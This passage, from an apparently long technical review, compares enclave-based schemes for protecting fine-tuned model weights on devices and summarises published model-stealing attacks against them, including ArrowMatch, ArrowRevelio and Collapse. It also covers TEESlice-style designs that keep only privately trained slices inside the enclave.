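| SOTER | Multiplies each layer by one number and keeps 20% of the weights in the enclave | 0.62 | 1.68 |
| TSQP | Hides a scale factor and trains the victim to differ from the public model | 0.62 | 1.64 |
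| TransLinkGuard | Shuffles the vectors | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| Tempo | Multiplies and shuffles the vectors | 0.62 | 1.68 |
| ShadowNet | Multiplies, shuffles and masks the vectors | 0.65 | 1.67 |
| No shield | None | – | 1.70 |

The naive attack did little better than guessing, and several of the schemes' designers had relied on this kind of test. With ArrowMatch, the attacker closed at least 75% of the gap between black-box and no-shield accuracy in all 60 combinations of scheme and victim. For GPT2-XL, black-box accuracy was 66.97% and no-shield accuracy was 94.95%. The five surrogates scored between 94.72% and 95.18%.

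TSQP is the only one of the five that tries to remove the similarity itself, by penalising it during training. The penalty made the attack slightly less accurate, but a stronger one would also make the victim model less accurate.

*CoreGuard* (2024) reports protection equal to full shielding with negligible overhead. *Game of Arrows* classes CoreGuard's scrambling as the same as TransLinkGuard's, so it didn't attack CoreGuard separately. CoreGuard uses one shuffled order for all layers, while TransLinkGuard uses a different one for each, and neither choice hides directions.

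The attack also worked when the vendor fine-tuned with rank-16 LoRA adapters. It reached 1.66 to 1.70 times the black-box baseline, compared with 1.75 times with no shield.

These results cover small models that choose from a fixed list of answers. The largest, GPT2-XL, has 1.5 billion weights. None of the experiments measured whether a stolen model could write text as well as the original. Larger models have longer weight vectors, which should be easier to match, so size offers no obvious protection. But a few labels may not repair small errors as well in a model that generates whole paragraphs.

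### ArrowCloak: one mask for every vector

*Game of Arrows* also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the vectors' directions. It replaces each weight vector w_i in a layer with

p_i w_i + q_i v

and then shuffles the results. Here p_i and q_i are secret numbers chosen for each vector, and v is a secret mask vector that the whole layer shares. The vendor makes v by adding up the layer's own weight vectors in secret proportions.

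Suppose p is 5, as in the earlier example, q is −30 and, for simplicity, the mask vector is (0, 0, 1). The exposed vector is then (10.5, 4.5, −20). Its cosine with its public original is −0.21, so direct matching no longer works.

ArrowCloak adds little computation because its vectors share one mask. For each token, the enclave computes the mask's output once, which takes n multiplications, then subtracts the right multiple of it from each of the GPU's results. Using a separate mask for each vector would take n times as much work.

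ArrowMatch averaged 60.0% accuracy against ArrowCloak, compared with 55.5% for a black-box attack and 90.1% with no shield. Its average relative accuracy was 1.10. Some victim models were less safe than average. For BERT on SST-2, the attack scored 73.51%, about halfway between the black-box baseline of 55.28% and the no-shield baseline of 91.86%.

The next table shows how long it took to process one input on a desktop computer with an SGX processor and a GTX 1080 graphics card. Slalom is an older system that divides the work the same way but doesn't scramble the weights.

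| Set-up | ViT-Base | GPT2-Base | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the enclave | 778 ms | 1,779 ms | 23,290 ms |
| ArrowCloak | 324 ms | 725 ms | 6,394 ms |
| Slalom, weights unprotected | 227 ms | 485 ms | 4,341 ms |

ArrowCloak was 2.4 to 3.6 times faster than full shielding, with the largest gain on the largest model. It took 42% to 50% longer than Slalom. But Slalom also splits the model and has slow transfers between the enclave and the GPU, and the comparison doesn't include a running time for the GPU alone. GPU computation took only 16% of ArrowCloak's running time, so an unprotected model would presumably run several times faster.

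### LoRO: a cheap mask that covers every weight

Xiong and colleagues, a second group that had attacked the existing schemes, presented LoRO at NeurIPS in December 2025. Their attack, "Model Stealing attack with Prior", relies on what the attacker already knows about the weights from the public model. It uses variance to find secret multipliers, as described earlier for SOTER, and pairs up similar vectors to undo shuffling. If a scheme alters only a few weights, the attacker locates them by their unusual gradients and retrains just those.

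All three methods depend on statistical patterns that the scrambling leaves in place. Adding a different random number to every weight would remove these patterns. But Xiong and colleagues point out that the random numbers for a model with 7 billion weights could take up several gigabytes, far more than the 128 MB typical of such enclaves.

LoRO addresses this with a low-rank mask. Like a LoRA adapter, the mask is the product of two thin matrices, so it changes every weight but takes little memory or computation. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-8 mask requires the enclave to do about 0.4% as many multiplications as the layer itself. LoRO saves more memory by building the masks for all layers from a few shared matrices, which reduces the total to tens of megabytes.

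Xiong and colleagues tested LoRO on SGX and TrustZone. They report that stealing was 0.94 times as accurate as a black-box attack, compared with at least 3.37 times for earlier methods. Inference took 1.49 times as long as without protection, against 112 times for a model run entirely in the enclave. LoRO doesn't require retraining and didn't make the model less accurate.

The attack that scored 3.37 wasn't necessarily twice as good as ArrowMatch, which averaged at most 1.70, because the two ratios use different black-box baselines. No surrogate can be more than 100% accurate, so a ratio of 3.37 requires a baseline below 30%, while the baselines in *Game of Arrows* ranged from 36% to 75%. The figure of 0.94 shows only that this particular attack got nothing useful from LoRO's exposed weights.

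ArrowCloak and LoRO both use low-rank masks. ArrowCloak's mask is a table of multiples of one vector, so it has rank 1, while LoRO's has a somewhat higher rank. In both schemes, the masks for all the weight vectors in a layer are built from the same small set of directions.

### August 2026: finding the shared mask

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* broke ArrowCloak by looking at all of a layer's vectors together. One exposed vector reveals little about the mask, but hundreds of vectors that each contain a different multiple of the same mask vary mainly along the mask's direction. This direction stands out even more because the mask is a sum of many weight vectors and is therefore long compared with each of them.

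Once the attacker knows the direction, they can ignore it in the public and exposed vectors and compare what is left. In the earlier example, the mask affects only the third number. Without that number, the exposed vector is (10.5, 4.5), which has a cosine of 0.998 with the original's (2, 1) and 0.06 with the other public vector's (1, −2). Ignoring one direction loses much less information in BERT, whose vectors have at least 768 numbers, than in this three-number example.

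The ArrowRevelio attack needs the public model and the exposed weights but no labelled examples. *Hiding Directions* measured the error in the estimated mask direction for layers of three models and found that it was at most 0.032 degrees. For each of six victim models, the attack returned at least 99.92% of the vectors to their correct positions. It took about 12 seconds for BERT.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Same answer as the victim |
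|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

*Hiding Directions* doesn't give black-box baselines. In *Game of Arrows*, black-box attacks on the same kinds of model and dataset scored 44%, 55% and 49%. The two papers attack different victim models, but the surrogates in *Hiding Directions* are so close to the originals that the exact baseline hardly matters.

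A fourth victim model marked growths in medical images, and the recovered version matched 98.35% of its output. The evidence is weaker for the last two models, which were image generators with LoRA adapters. Given the same prompts and random starting points as the original, the recovered emoji generator drew the right subject but changed details such as accessories and backgrounds.

ArrowRevelio needs the exact public model the vendor started from. When *Hiding Directions* substituted an independently trained GPT-2, the attack matched only 0.09% of the vectors and the surrogate's accuracy fell to 51.83%, close to guessing on SST-2. But keeping the starting model secret is not a reliable defence. The right model produced far clearer matches than the wrong one, so an attacker can try several candidates and see which fits.

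### Why the mathematical argument for ArrowCloak failed

*Game of Arrows* had supported ArrowCloak with a cryptographic argument as well as experiments. It connected the scheme to Learning with Errors (LWE), the problem of solving a large set of equations that contain small random errors. Cryptographers believe LWE is hard to solve, and several encryption methods depend on that difficulty.

*Hiding Directions* found that the argument for ArrowCloak being as hard to break as LWE runs in the wrong direction. To show that a scheme is as hard to break as LWE is to solve, its designers must show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve LWE. *Game of Arrows* instead rewrote ArrowCloak's equations to look like an LWE problem, treating the changes from fine-tuning as the random errors. Easy problems can look like LWE too. If the errors are all zero, for example, school algebra is enough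 to solve the equations.

LWE requires the known numbers in the equations to be random and the errors to be independent of them, but in ArrowCloak both the numbers and the errors depend on the victim's weights. The conversion to whole numbers also left out a scaling step, so the resulting equations don't hold.

*Game of Arrows* had checked that the changes from fine-tuning followed a bell curve and were large enough. In *Hiding Directions*, all 73 protected layers of BERT passed both checks, and the attack still recovered the order of every vector. (*MOSAIC*, a preprint from July 2026, had also found a fault in the LWE argument, but its authors didn't try to recover a model.)

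### The cost of a larger mask

An obvious fix is to use more mask vectors. *Hiding Directions* tried this on BERT with SST-2 and compared the enclave's extra work with the work needed to run all the protected multiplications inside it.

| Mask rank | Vectors matched | Same answer as the victim | Enclave's extra work, relative to full shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ArrowCloak) | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
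| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

At rank 512, the surrogate agreed with the victim no more often than a coin flip would, but the enclave did as much arithmetic as it would have done running those layers without the GPU. At rank 256, the enclave did half as much arithmetic, but the surrogate still gave the victim's answer about three-quarters of the time.

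The attack could match almost every vector even at rank 512. It lost the part of each weight vector that lay in the same directions as the mask, because it couldn't separate the two. An attacker who made some queries might recover some of that part by training, but this experiment didn't try it. *Hiding Directions* recommends that designers hide both the direction of each vector and any pattern that the vectors share, but it doesn't propose a secure replacement.

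### September 2026: Collapse and a whole class of schemes

A vendor might hope to be safer by combining several kinds of scrambling. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that this doesn't help if the vendor keeps using the same basic operations. They found four in the earlier schemes:

- shuffling the weight vectors
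- multiplying each vector by a secret number
- changing a small fraction of the weights (a sparse mask)
- adding a low-rank mask

Any efficient sequence of these operations, however long, is equivalent to

(W + S + L) D Π

where W is the original weight matrix, S is a sparse mask, L is a low-rank mask, D multiplies the vectors and Π shuffles them. For instance, two low-rank masks add up to another low-rank mask. Shuffling the vectors and then multiplying them gives the same result as multiplying them by the same numbers in a different order and then shuffling. So an attack that defeats this one combination should defeat every scheme built only from these operations.

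All of these scrambling methods share a weakness: they preserve most of each vector's direction. Shuffling and multiplying don't change it, and a sparse mask changes it only slightly. A low-rank mask can change a vector a great deal, but only in a few directions. For example, a rank-2 mask on vectors of 768 numbers leaves 766 of the 768 independent directions untouched.

The attacker still has to find out which directions the mask uses. Many schemes change their secrets regularly so that an attacker can't study one scrambled copy for long, but each change gives the attacker a new scrambled copy of the same weights. Collapse, the attack by Zhou and colleagues, takes advantage of this. The low-rank masks differ from copy to copy while the weights stay the same, so comparing copies helps to separate the two. Changing the secrets more often can therefore make the model easier to steal.

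Zhou and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and task. They fine-tuned BERT-Base, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on each of MNLI, QNLI and SST-2, and ViT-Base on CIFAR-100. The Qwen models are recent language models with about 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. As before, the attacker had the public model and labels for up to 1% of the training data.

| Protection | Surrogate's average accuracy | Relative accuracy | Recovered share of the gap |
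|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the enclave (black-box) | 62.51% | 1.00 | 0% |
| NNSplitter (sparse mask) | 90.54% | 1.45 | 98% |
| TSQP | 90.53% | 1.45 | 98% |
| TransLinkGuard | 90.59% | 1.45 | 98% |
| LoRO | 90.63% | 1.45 | 98% |
| ArrowCloak | 90.33% | 1.45 | 97% |
| All four operations combined | 89.97% | 1.44 | 96% |
| No shield | 91.11% | 1.46 | 100% |

The recovered shares are calculated here from the average accuracies. Each accuracy comes from a single run, so a one-point difference between schemes is not meaningful, but the difference of about 28 points from the black-box baseline is far too large to be noise.

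The result for LoRO contradicts its designers' figure of 0.94, probably because the attacks were different. Xiong and colleagues looked for patterns in single weights and simple vector matches, which LoRO hides, while Collapse targets the low-rank mask itself.

### How far the attack reaches

Zhou and colleagues applied only the scrambling step of each scheme to the weights and didn't run the complete systems. This probably makes little difference for LoRO, because its sharing of mask components between layers seems more likely to help an attacker than hinder one.

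Removing a low-rank mask in this way requires at least four differently scrambled copies of each weight matrix, so a vendor could prevent it by never changing LoRO's secrets. But ArrowRevelio needs only one copy and worked on higher-rank versions of ArrowCloak. It would be the natural attack to try next on LoRO, though neither 2026 paper reports trying it. It might fail if LoRO's masks were small enough not to stand out from the weights, but smaller masks would also hide less.

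In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues assume that the sparse mask stays the same when the other secrets change. They describe how they would adapt the attack if the mask changed too, but do not report testing this adaptation.

GroupCover is outside this class because it mixes weight vectors, which makes more work for the enclave. Zhou and colleagues suspect that an attacker could use the public model to work out which vectors are mixed, since GroupCover groups them by how close they are to one another. *Game of Arrows* left GroupCover out of its tests because of the extra work for the enclave, so neither paper shows how well it protects a transformer.

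### Mixing vectors and rows

Zhou and colleagues added two operations to get outside the class with little extra computation. The first replaces each weight vector with a secret combination of two vectors, which points in a different direction from both. The second does the same to the rows of the weight matrix, with a matching change to the data that the enclave sends to the GPU. Each vector mixes with only one other, so the enclave can still undo the changes quickly.

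Against this scheme, Collapse averaged 62.23% accuracy over nine combinations of model and task, or 1.00 times the black-box baseline. This average slightly overstates the protection because it includes two results of 0.78 times the baseline, and an attacker can always fall back on a black-box attack. Counting every result below 1.00 as 1.00 raises the average to 1.06. In the worst case for the vendor, Qwen2.5-0.5B on SST-2, the surrogate scored 66.94%, which closed 37% of the gap between the black-box attack (51.17%) and an attack with no shield (94.14%).

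Zhou and colleagues say they don't claim the scheme is secure. They tested it against the unmodified Collapse attack and left attacks designed for the new operations to future work. Such attacks seem likely to make progress, because each exposed vector still depends on only two original vectors, and the attacker has a close approximation of both in the public model. Mixing the rows makes it harder to compare the exposed vectors with the public ones, but it adds only a few secrets per row.

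With Zhou and colleagues' scheme, one block of BERT took 903 milliseconds, about the same as the 923 milliseconds ArrowCloak took on the same prototype. The GPU used less than 5 of the 903 milliseconds, and most of the rest was spent moving data and undoing the scrambling. A better-built system would presumably spend less time moving data between the enclave and the GPU. Zhou and colleagues don't report how long the block takes when run entirely in the enclave, so we can't tell from their timings how much time the partition saves or whether the scheme is worth using.

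### Schemes that promise more

So far, the evidence for each scheme has been that a particular attack failed, so a better attack could overturn it. A proof could be more durable, but only if it addresses the right problem. ArrowCloak's LWE argument did not, and ShadowNet's theorem had a similar flaw because it assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the original weights.

*Amulet*, from December 2025, scrambles the entire network, so the GPU can run all of it and the enclave only prepares the input and decodes the output. The paper offers an information-theoretic proof that the scrambled model doesn't leak the original weights. Such a proof doesn't rely on any problem being hard to compute, so faster computers or better algorithms can't undermine it.

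A result Claude Shannon published in 1949 limits what such a proof can establish. He showed that a cipher can hide a message perfectly only if the secret key contains at least as much information as the message. In *Amulet*, the scrambled network and the enclave's secrets are together enough to reproduce everything the original network does. If those secrets are much smaller than the network, the scrambled copy can't perfectly hide what the network does. The proof must then cover something narrower, such as the exact values of the weights, or rest on assumptions about how the weights and the secrets are distributed. A thief doesn't need the exact values, since a surrogate with slightly different weights can perform the same task.

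Neither *Hiding Directions* nor Zhou and colleagues tested *Amulet*, so it is not known whether the attacks of 2025 and 2026 apply to it. ArrowMatch would work if *Amulet*'s scrambled vectors kept their directions, and the two newer attacks would be relevant if it hid those directions with low-rank masks. If it mixes whole layers thoroughly, an attacker would need a new method.

*SLIM*, an ICML 2026 paper by Wang, Guan and colleagues, similarly argues that earlier schemes with security guarantees are slow because they use the enclave too often, while the fast ones are insecure. It proposes SLIM as a scheme that is both secure and fast. The 2026 attack papers don't test SLIM either. A guarantee for it would have to hold against an attacker who has the public model and sees every scrambled layer, including any copies made with new secrets, because attackers used those advantages to defeat ArrowCloak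 and LoRO.

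## How can a model be trained so that its exposed part holds nothing private?

The vendor can divide the model before training it on private data. The vendor starts with a public model, freezes its weights so that training can't change them, and attaches small new modules that learn the private task. After training, the frozen weights are still the ones anybody can download, so they can run on the GPU, and only the new modules need the enclave. Zhang and colleagues call this partition-before-training, and they proposed a system based on it, TEESlice, in the same paper as the benchmark.

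The five designs in the benchmark use the opposite order. Each step of training changes a weight w to

w − η × ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The gradient, ∂L/∂w, depends on the private examples and is rarely exactly zero. After thousands of steps, no cut through the network can separate what the public model knew from what the private data added. A frozen weight skips this step and keeps its public value.

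If the exposed weights are identical to a public model's, an attacker gains nothing by reading them on the GPU, because a black-box attacker can download the same weights. Any attack that uses them works equally well against a fully shielded model. This argument is stronger than showing that a particular attack fails, because it also applies to better attacks.

The argument assumes that the enclave is secure and that the data crossing its boundary doesn't reveal the private modules. It also requires the vendor to freeze everything it exposes, including the running averages of layer outputs that many image networks store. Common training software updates these averages even when the weights are frozen, so a vendor who overlooked them would expose a few statistics about the private data.

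### Public layers first, private layers last

Schlögl and Böhme (2020), in *eNNclave*, made the central argument three years before TEESlice. They froze the convolutional layers of a public network and trained new fully connected layers after them. The new layers ran in an SGX enclave and the public ones outside it. One of their examples was a face-recognition login on company laptops, where a thief should not be able to identify the employees from the model.

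Unlike TEESlice, the design sends data into the enclave only once and releases only the final label. The data sent in is the output of public layers applied to the customer's own picture, so the vendor has no reason to hide it from the customer.

Freezing the early layers lowered accuracy somewhat. Schlögl and Böhme trained VGG-16, already pretrained on ImageNet, to recognise 67 kinds of indoor scene. It scored 59.7% when all the weights could change and 57.1% with the convolutions frozen. When they started from a network trained on pictures of places instead, the scores were 62.9% and 60.1%. Freezing also lowered the accuracy of a small text model that rated music reviews, from 48.5% to 47.0%.

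In the benchmark's re-run of eNNclave, the average accuracy loss was much larger, at 34%, and Zhang and colleagues excluded the method from their main comparison because of its low accuracy. The re-run trained only the last layer, whereas the original VGG-16 experiment trained three layers with about five million weights. This may explain part of the difference, because a single layer can weight the public features but can't combine them into more complex ones.

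The 34% may also be a misprint. Zhang and colleagues describe it as about ten times TEESlice's loss of 0.34%, which would be about 3.4%. That would fit the original experiments, where the relative losses were between 3.1% and 4.5%.

But frozen features can lose a lot of accuracy on some tasks. *NetTailor* (Morgado and Vasconcelos, 2019) compared several ways of adapting a public ResNet50 to five picture datasets. A new classifier on frozen features averaged 63.1% accuracy, while the paper's own method averaged 84.5%. On a dataset of car models, the scores were 52.8% and 90.6%. Public features that distinguish cars from dogs may not distinguish two makes of car, and a private module at the end of the network can't recover details that the earlier layers discarded.

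### A corrector for an exposed network

One way around this is to let the enclave contribute at every depth. *MirrorNet* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) placed a complete network on the untrusted side and a much thinner copy, with one to four channels per convolutional layer, in the enclave. Each exposed layer sends part of its output to the thin network. At the end, the enclave adds the two networks' scores and returns only a label. On a Raspberry Pi, this added less than 1% to the running time of three VGG networks.

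MirrorNet's weakness is that its exposed network is trained on private data. Liu and colleagues train both networks together, starting from random weights, and rely on the exposed one performing badly by itself. How badly it performs depends on the network, as the CIFAR-10 accuracies in the table show.

| Network | Channels in the enclave | Exposed network alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
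| VGG-7 | 4 | 73.3% | 91.9% |
| VGG-16 | 4 | 86.1% | 94.7% |
| VGG-16 | 1 | 94.3% | 94.5% |

A thief who copied the exposed VGG-16 would have at least 86.1% accuracy before making any queries. The enclave hides less for larger networks, presumably because a large exposed network can learn most of the task on its own.

These figures also measure the exposed network without any further training. Liu and colleagues argue that a thief would have to retrain it from scratch, but a thief could keep the weights and fine-tune them. In the same paper, they replaced the last layer of LeNet-5, an early image network, with a random one and restored the original accuracy by fine-tuning for 20 passes over 1% of the training data. They don't report the same attack on MirrorNet.

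### Small layers beside a frozen network

NetTailor keeps one frozen public network and gives each task a set of small new layers that run alongside it at every depth. However, Morgado and Vasconcelos designed it to save memory, so that a device such as a robot could perform many recognition tasks without storing a full network for each one.

The output of layer i in the combined network is

x_i = α_i L_i(x_{i−1}) + Σ_p α_p A_p(x_p)

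where L_i is the frozen public layer and each A_p is a new layer that brings in the output of an earlier layer p. (In a ResNet, a "layer" here is a block of two or three convolutions.) The numbers α are importance scalars. Training adjusts them along with the new layers, and those that meet at a given point always add up to 1, so one path can gain influence only if another loses it.

The new layers are small because they use filters of 1 by 1 instead of 3 by 3. In a network with 64 channels, a standard ResNet block has two convolutions and

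2 × 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 73,728 weights,

while a 1 by 1 convolution has 64 × 64 = 4,096, or one eighteenth as many. It can mix the channels at each position in a picture, but it can't detect a pattern that spreads over neighbouring positions. The frozen layers still do that work.

Training minimises a loss with three parts:

loss = classification error + γ₁ × expected complexity + γ₂ × distance from a teacher

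The expected complexity is the number of operations in each block, weighted by the probability that the block is kept after pruning, and summed over all blocks. The teacher is an ordinary fine-tuned copy of the public network, and the combined network is trained to match both its internal and final outputs. Morgado and Vasconcelos set γ₁ to 0.3 and γ₂ to 10. Without the teacher, accuracy fell noticeably on the smaller datasets they tried. All of the teacher's weights contain information from the training data, but a vendor can delete the teacher before shipping the model.

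At the start of training, the importance scalars give much more weight to the public network than to the new layers. With three new layers at each point, the frozen layer has a scalar of about 0.95 and each new layer about 0.017. After training, NetTailor removes any new layer whose scalar is below 0.05, so a new layer stays only if its scalar has roughly tripled.

For each task, NetTailor added new weights equal to about 8% of those in the public network. For ResNet34 that was 1.9 million weights, which is few for a robot with a GPU but, according to Zhang and colleagues, too many for a small enclave. NetTailor also had no way to hide the data passing between the new layers and the public ones, because they all ran in the same place.

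### How TEESlice makes the private part small

In TEESlice, the backbone is the public network and each slice is a new layer. Zhang and colleagues used ResNet18 as the backbone for every victim, including AlexNet and VGG networks. The finished model is therefore built to match the victim's accuracy but can have a different architecture.

Training begins with more slices than the enclave can hold. One slice connects each pair of backbone layers less than three apart, so layer 5 receives slices from layers 3 and 4. As in NetTailor, each slice has an importance scalar, and the loss penalises mistakes and complexity. This stage and the pruning that follows each take half as long as training the victim.

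The pruning loop works as follows:

1. Remove every slice whose importance scalar is below 0.05.
2. Measure the model's accuracy. If it is above 99% of the victim's, save the model and remove the n least important slices. Otherwise, remove nothing.
3. Retrain the model and go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Return the last saved model.

In an invented example, the victim is right 80% of the time, so the limit is 0.99 × 80 = 79.2%. Training has produced five slices, A to E, with importance scalars of 0.30, 0.21, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.03. The loop removes one slice at a time and runs for five rounds. For simplicity, the slices keep the same order of importance throughout.

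The first step removes E, because 0.03 is below 0.05. The rounds then go like this:

| Round | Slices | Accuracy | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 79.9% | Save the model, remove D, retrain |
| 2 | A, B, C | 78.8% | Retrain |
| 3 | A, B, C | 79.5% | Save the model, remove C, retrain |
| 4 | A, B | 77.1% | Retrain |
| 5 | A, B | 78.0% | Retrain and stop |

The loop returns the model saved in round 3, which has three slices. In round 2, removing D pushed accuracy below the limit, but retraining the remaining slices made up for the loss. With only two slices, the model did not recover in the time available.

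The 1% limit is relative, and it apparently wasn't enforced. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the published TEESlice model scored about 4% below the victim in relative terms. If the loop had worked as described, it would not have saved this model.

TEESlice's loop prunes by accuracy alone and never simulates a theft, because every candidate keeps all its trained weights in the enclave. TensorShield, by contrast, has to run repeated attacks on its own partition to find out how much to hide. Zhang and colleagues point out that a badly chosen n or number of rounds would make the TEESlice model slower but wouldn't expose anything more.

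The pruning leaves one trace of the private data, the pattern of surviving slices. An attacker may be able to infer part of it from how the enclave uses the GPU, and Zhang and colleagues assume by default that the attacker knows the pattern. It contains very little information, though, because 20 possible slices give at most 20 yes-or-no facts, while a single slice may have thousands of weights.

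### Running the model on both sides

The slices run in the enclave and the backbone's linear layers run on the GPU. The backbone's non-linear layers, such as ReLU, contain nothing private, but they also run in the enclave because the GPU can't easily apply them to data that the enclave has disguised. They account for only about 1.5% of the computation.

The enclave has to disguise that data because the slices feed their results back into the backbone. Suppose an attacker could see the inputs and outputs of a slice with 64 input channels and 64 output channels. The slice applies the same 4,096 weights at every position in the picture, and each position gives 64 equations, so as few as 64 suitable positions would determine every weight. One picture could supply them, and training the slice separately would then have achieved nothing. TEESlice therefore masks the data with a one-time pad and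 also checks the GPU's results.

A design without this feedback avoids the problem. *Gecko* (2026) uses a frozen public network on the customer's side and a private predictor, but it has no enclave. The customer encrypts the public features, and the vendor's server computes on them without decrypting them. Like eNNclave, it sends data only from the public part to the private part. It draws features from several layers of the public network instead of just the last one, which should recover some of the detail that eNNclave loses. Unlike TEESlice's slices, Gecko's predictor still can't change how the public layers process a picture.

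### Adapters as slices for language models

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) fit this scheme well because they already leave the public weights frozen and train only a small set of added weights. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues suggested using these adapters as slices, and Li and colleagues developed the design a year later.

Li and colleagues tested the design on image transformers. They used rank-4 adapters on two linear layers in each block's attention module, which gave 24 slices in the smaller models and 48 in the larger ones. For a 768-by-768 layer, such an adapter has 1/96 as many weights as the layer.

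The pruning loop is almost the same, but Li and colleagues measure an adapter's importance by adding up the absolute values of its weights, and they remove the adapters with the smallest totals. They do this because they found importance scalars hard to train in large models.

This measure is rough because it can change when the adapter's effect doesn't. The effect depends on the product of the adapter's two matrices, BA, which stays the same if B is doubled and A is halved. But if the absolute values in each matrix first add up to 10, that change raises the total from 20 to 25. The loop might then keep a less useful adapter and remove a better one, which could waste time in the enclave or reduce accuracy somewhat but wouldn't expose private weights.

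Attention is harder to divide between the enclave and the GPU. An ordinary linear layer multiplies the customer's data by fixed weights, so the enclave can choose a mask and compute its effect in advance. Attention multiplies one piece of the customer's data by another, so the effect of the masks can't be fully computed before the data arrives. To remove them afterwards, the enclave would have to do multiplications that take as much work as the attention step itself.

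Li and colleagues get around this by replacing some attention modules with linear ones, which use a learned weight matrix where ordinary attention multiplies data by data. Linear attention is less accurate, so the model learns which modules it can afford to replace. During training, each attention module produces

β × (ordinary attention) + (1 − β) × (linear attention)

and the loss includes the sum of all the βs, which pushes them down. If β falls to 0.05 in one block and stays at 0.9 in another, the vendor replaces the first module and keeps the second. The kept module presumably has to run in the enclave. That could be expensive, since *Game of Arrows* put attention at about a quarter of a transformer's computation.

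The replacement also creates a problem that Li and colleagues don't discuss. The weight matrix in a linear attention module doesn't exist in the public model, so somebody has to train it. If the vendor trains it on private data and then runs it on the GPU, the exposed part again contains something private. A one-time pad wouldn't help, because it hides the data but not the weights. The vendor could avoid the problem by training the linear modules on public data and freezing them before adding the adapters, or by keeping them in the enclave. The paper describes neither option, and its loss function suggests that everything trains together.

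Vendors who leave attention unchanged don't have this problem, and several later systems keep only adapters private. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a service in which several providers each contribute an adapter containing specialist knowledge. The adapters stay in enclaves while a shared backbone runs on untrusted GPUs. Since the adapters are separate, the service can also charge for or withdraw each one individually.

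LoRATEE follows the same pattern, according to *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026). That paper's own system runs both the adapter and the public model inside a protected virtual machine, because it aims to protect the customer's prompts as well as the adapter. It also has to make sure that nobody has swapped the public model for another one, since changing the weights can change the answers even though the weights aren't secret.

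### When there is no public backbone

Partition-before-training protects only what a model learns on top of public weights. If a company trains its whole network privately from random weights, it has no public part to put on the GPU. It could freeze its own network and add slices, but putting that network on the GPU would expose everything the network learned before it was frozen.

If a company trains a base model on its own medical records and then makes an adapter for each hospital, keeping the adapters in an enclave would protect what the model learned from each hospital. But the base model, which may have cost far more to make, would be readable on every customer's device.

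The company could start again from a public backbone and train slices to match its private model. TEESlice does not require the victim to be derived from the backbone, as the AlexNet and VGG victims show. Whether this works depends on how useful the public features are for the company's task. If they are poor, the pruning loop may never reach 99% of the private model's accuracy, in which case it returns no model. The company would then need larger slices, which means more computation in the enclave.

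The benchmark provides little evidence about such cases, because all its victim models started from public weights and all its tasks used ordinary photographs, for which good public models exist. A company whose private model is much better than any public one has the most to lose from theft and would probably find it hardest to fit that advantage into a few small slices.

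## How close do private slices come to hiding the whole model?

In the published tests, private slices protect a model almost as well as hiding all of it. Attacks on TEESlice were on average 1.32 times as accurate as attacks on a fully shielded model, compared with 3.85 to 4.56 times for the five older partitions. The remaining gap between TEESlice and full shielding probably comes from differences between the experiments rather than leakage from the exposed weights. The main drawback is speed. The protected image models ran about five times slower than an ordinary ResNet18 on the GPU, though more than seven times faster than a ResNet18 inside the enclave. There is much less evidence for language models.

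### How accurate the stolen copies were

Zhang and colleagues attacked TEESlice the same way they had attacked the older partitions. The attacker knew the public backbone and the position and structure of every slice, but not the slices' weights. Stealing averaged 1.23 times the black-box baseline for the original 12 victims. When Li and colleagues extended the experiment to 20 victims, the average rose to 1.32.

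The next table shows results averaged over the five networks trained on each dataset. The last column gives the lowest and highest share of the gap recovered among those five.

| Dataset | Black-box | TEESlice | No shield | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.4% | 26.4% | 91.2% | −9% to 21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 10.2% | 72.6% | −10% to 2% |
| STL10 | 19.3% | 31.3% | 86.4% | 11% to 23% |
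| UTKFace | 46.4% | 49.6% | 90.1% | 1% to 14% |

No attack on TEESlice recovered a quarter of the gap, and the median share was about 10%, compared with medians above 90% for the older partitions. But the attack on TEESlice beat the black-box baseline for 15 of the 20 victims, sometimes by a wide margin. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, it reached 30.87% against a baseline of 14.62%, recovering about 21% of the gap. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, it fell below the baseline, reaching 10.90% against 15.41%.

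Li and colleagues describe all 20 TEESlice results as comparable with black-box protection, but they were stricter with the older designs. When they searched for each older design's least demanding safe setting, they apparently tolerated a gap of no more than about two points above the baseline. TEESlice exceeded the baseline by more than that for 13 of the 20 victim models, so it would have failed the same test. Either TEESlice leaks a little or the baseline is too unreliable to measure differences this small.

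### Leakage or a different surrogate?

The difference in accuracy may not come from leakage, because the two attacks use different surrogates. The attacker trains a public VGG16 when attacking a fully shielded VGG16, but a ResNet18 with slices attached when attacking TEESlice. Some networks learn more than others from a few hundred labels, so the accuracy could differ even if the exposed weights leaked nothing.

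Zhang and colleagues tested two other attackers against TEESlice. One knew which public backbone TEESlice used but nothing about the slices, and trained a plain ResNet18. The other knew the original victim's architecture and trained a public copy of it. The table gives averages of the individual results for the 20 victims.

| Target | Surrogate | Average accuracy | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
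| Fully shielded model | Victim's architecture | 23.8% | 1.00 |
| TEESlice | Victim's architecture | 29.3% | 1.30 |
| TEESlice | Backbone only | 31.5% | 1.46 |
| TEESlice | Backbone and slices | 29.4% | 1.32 |

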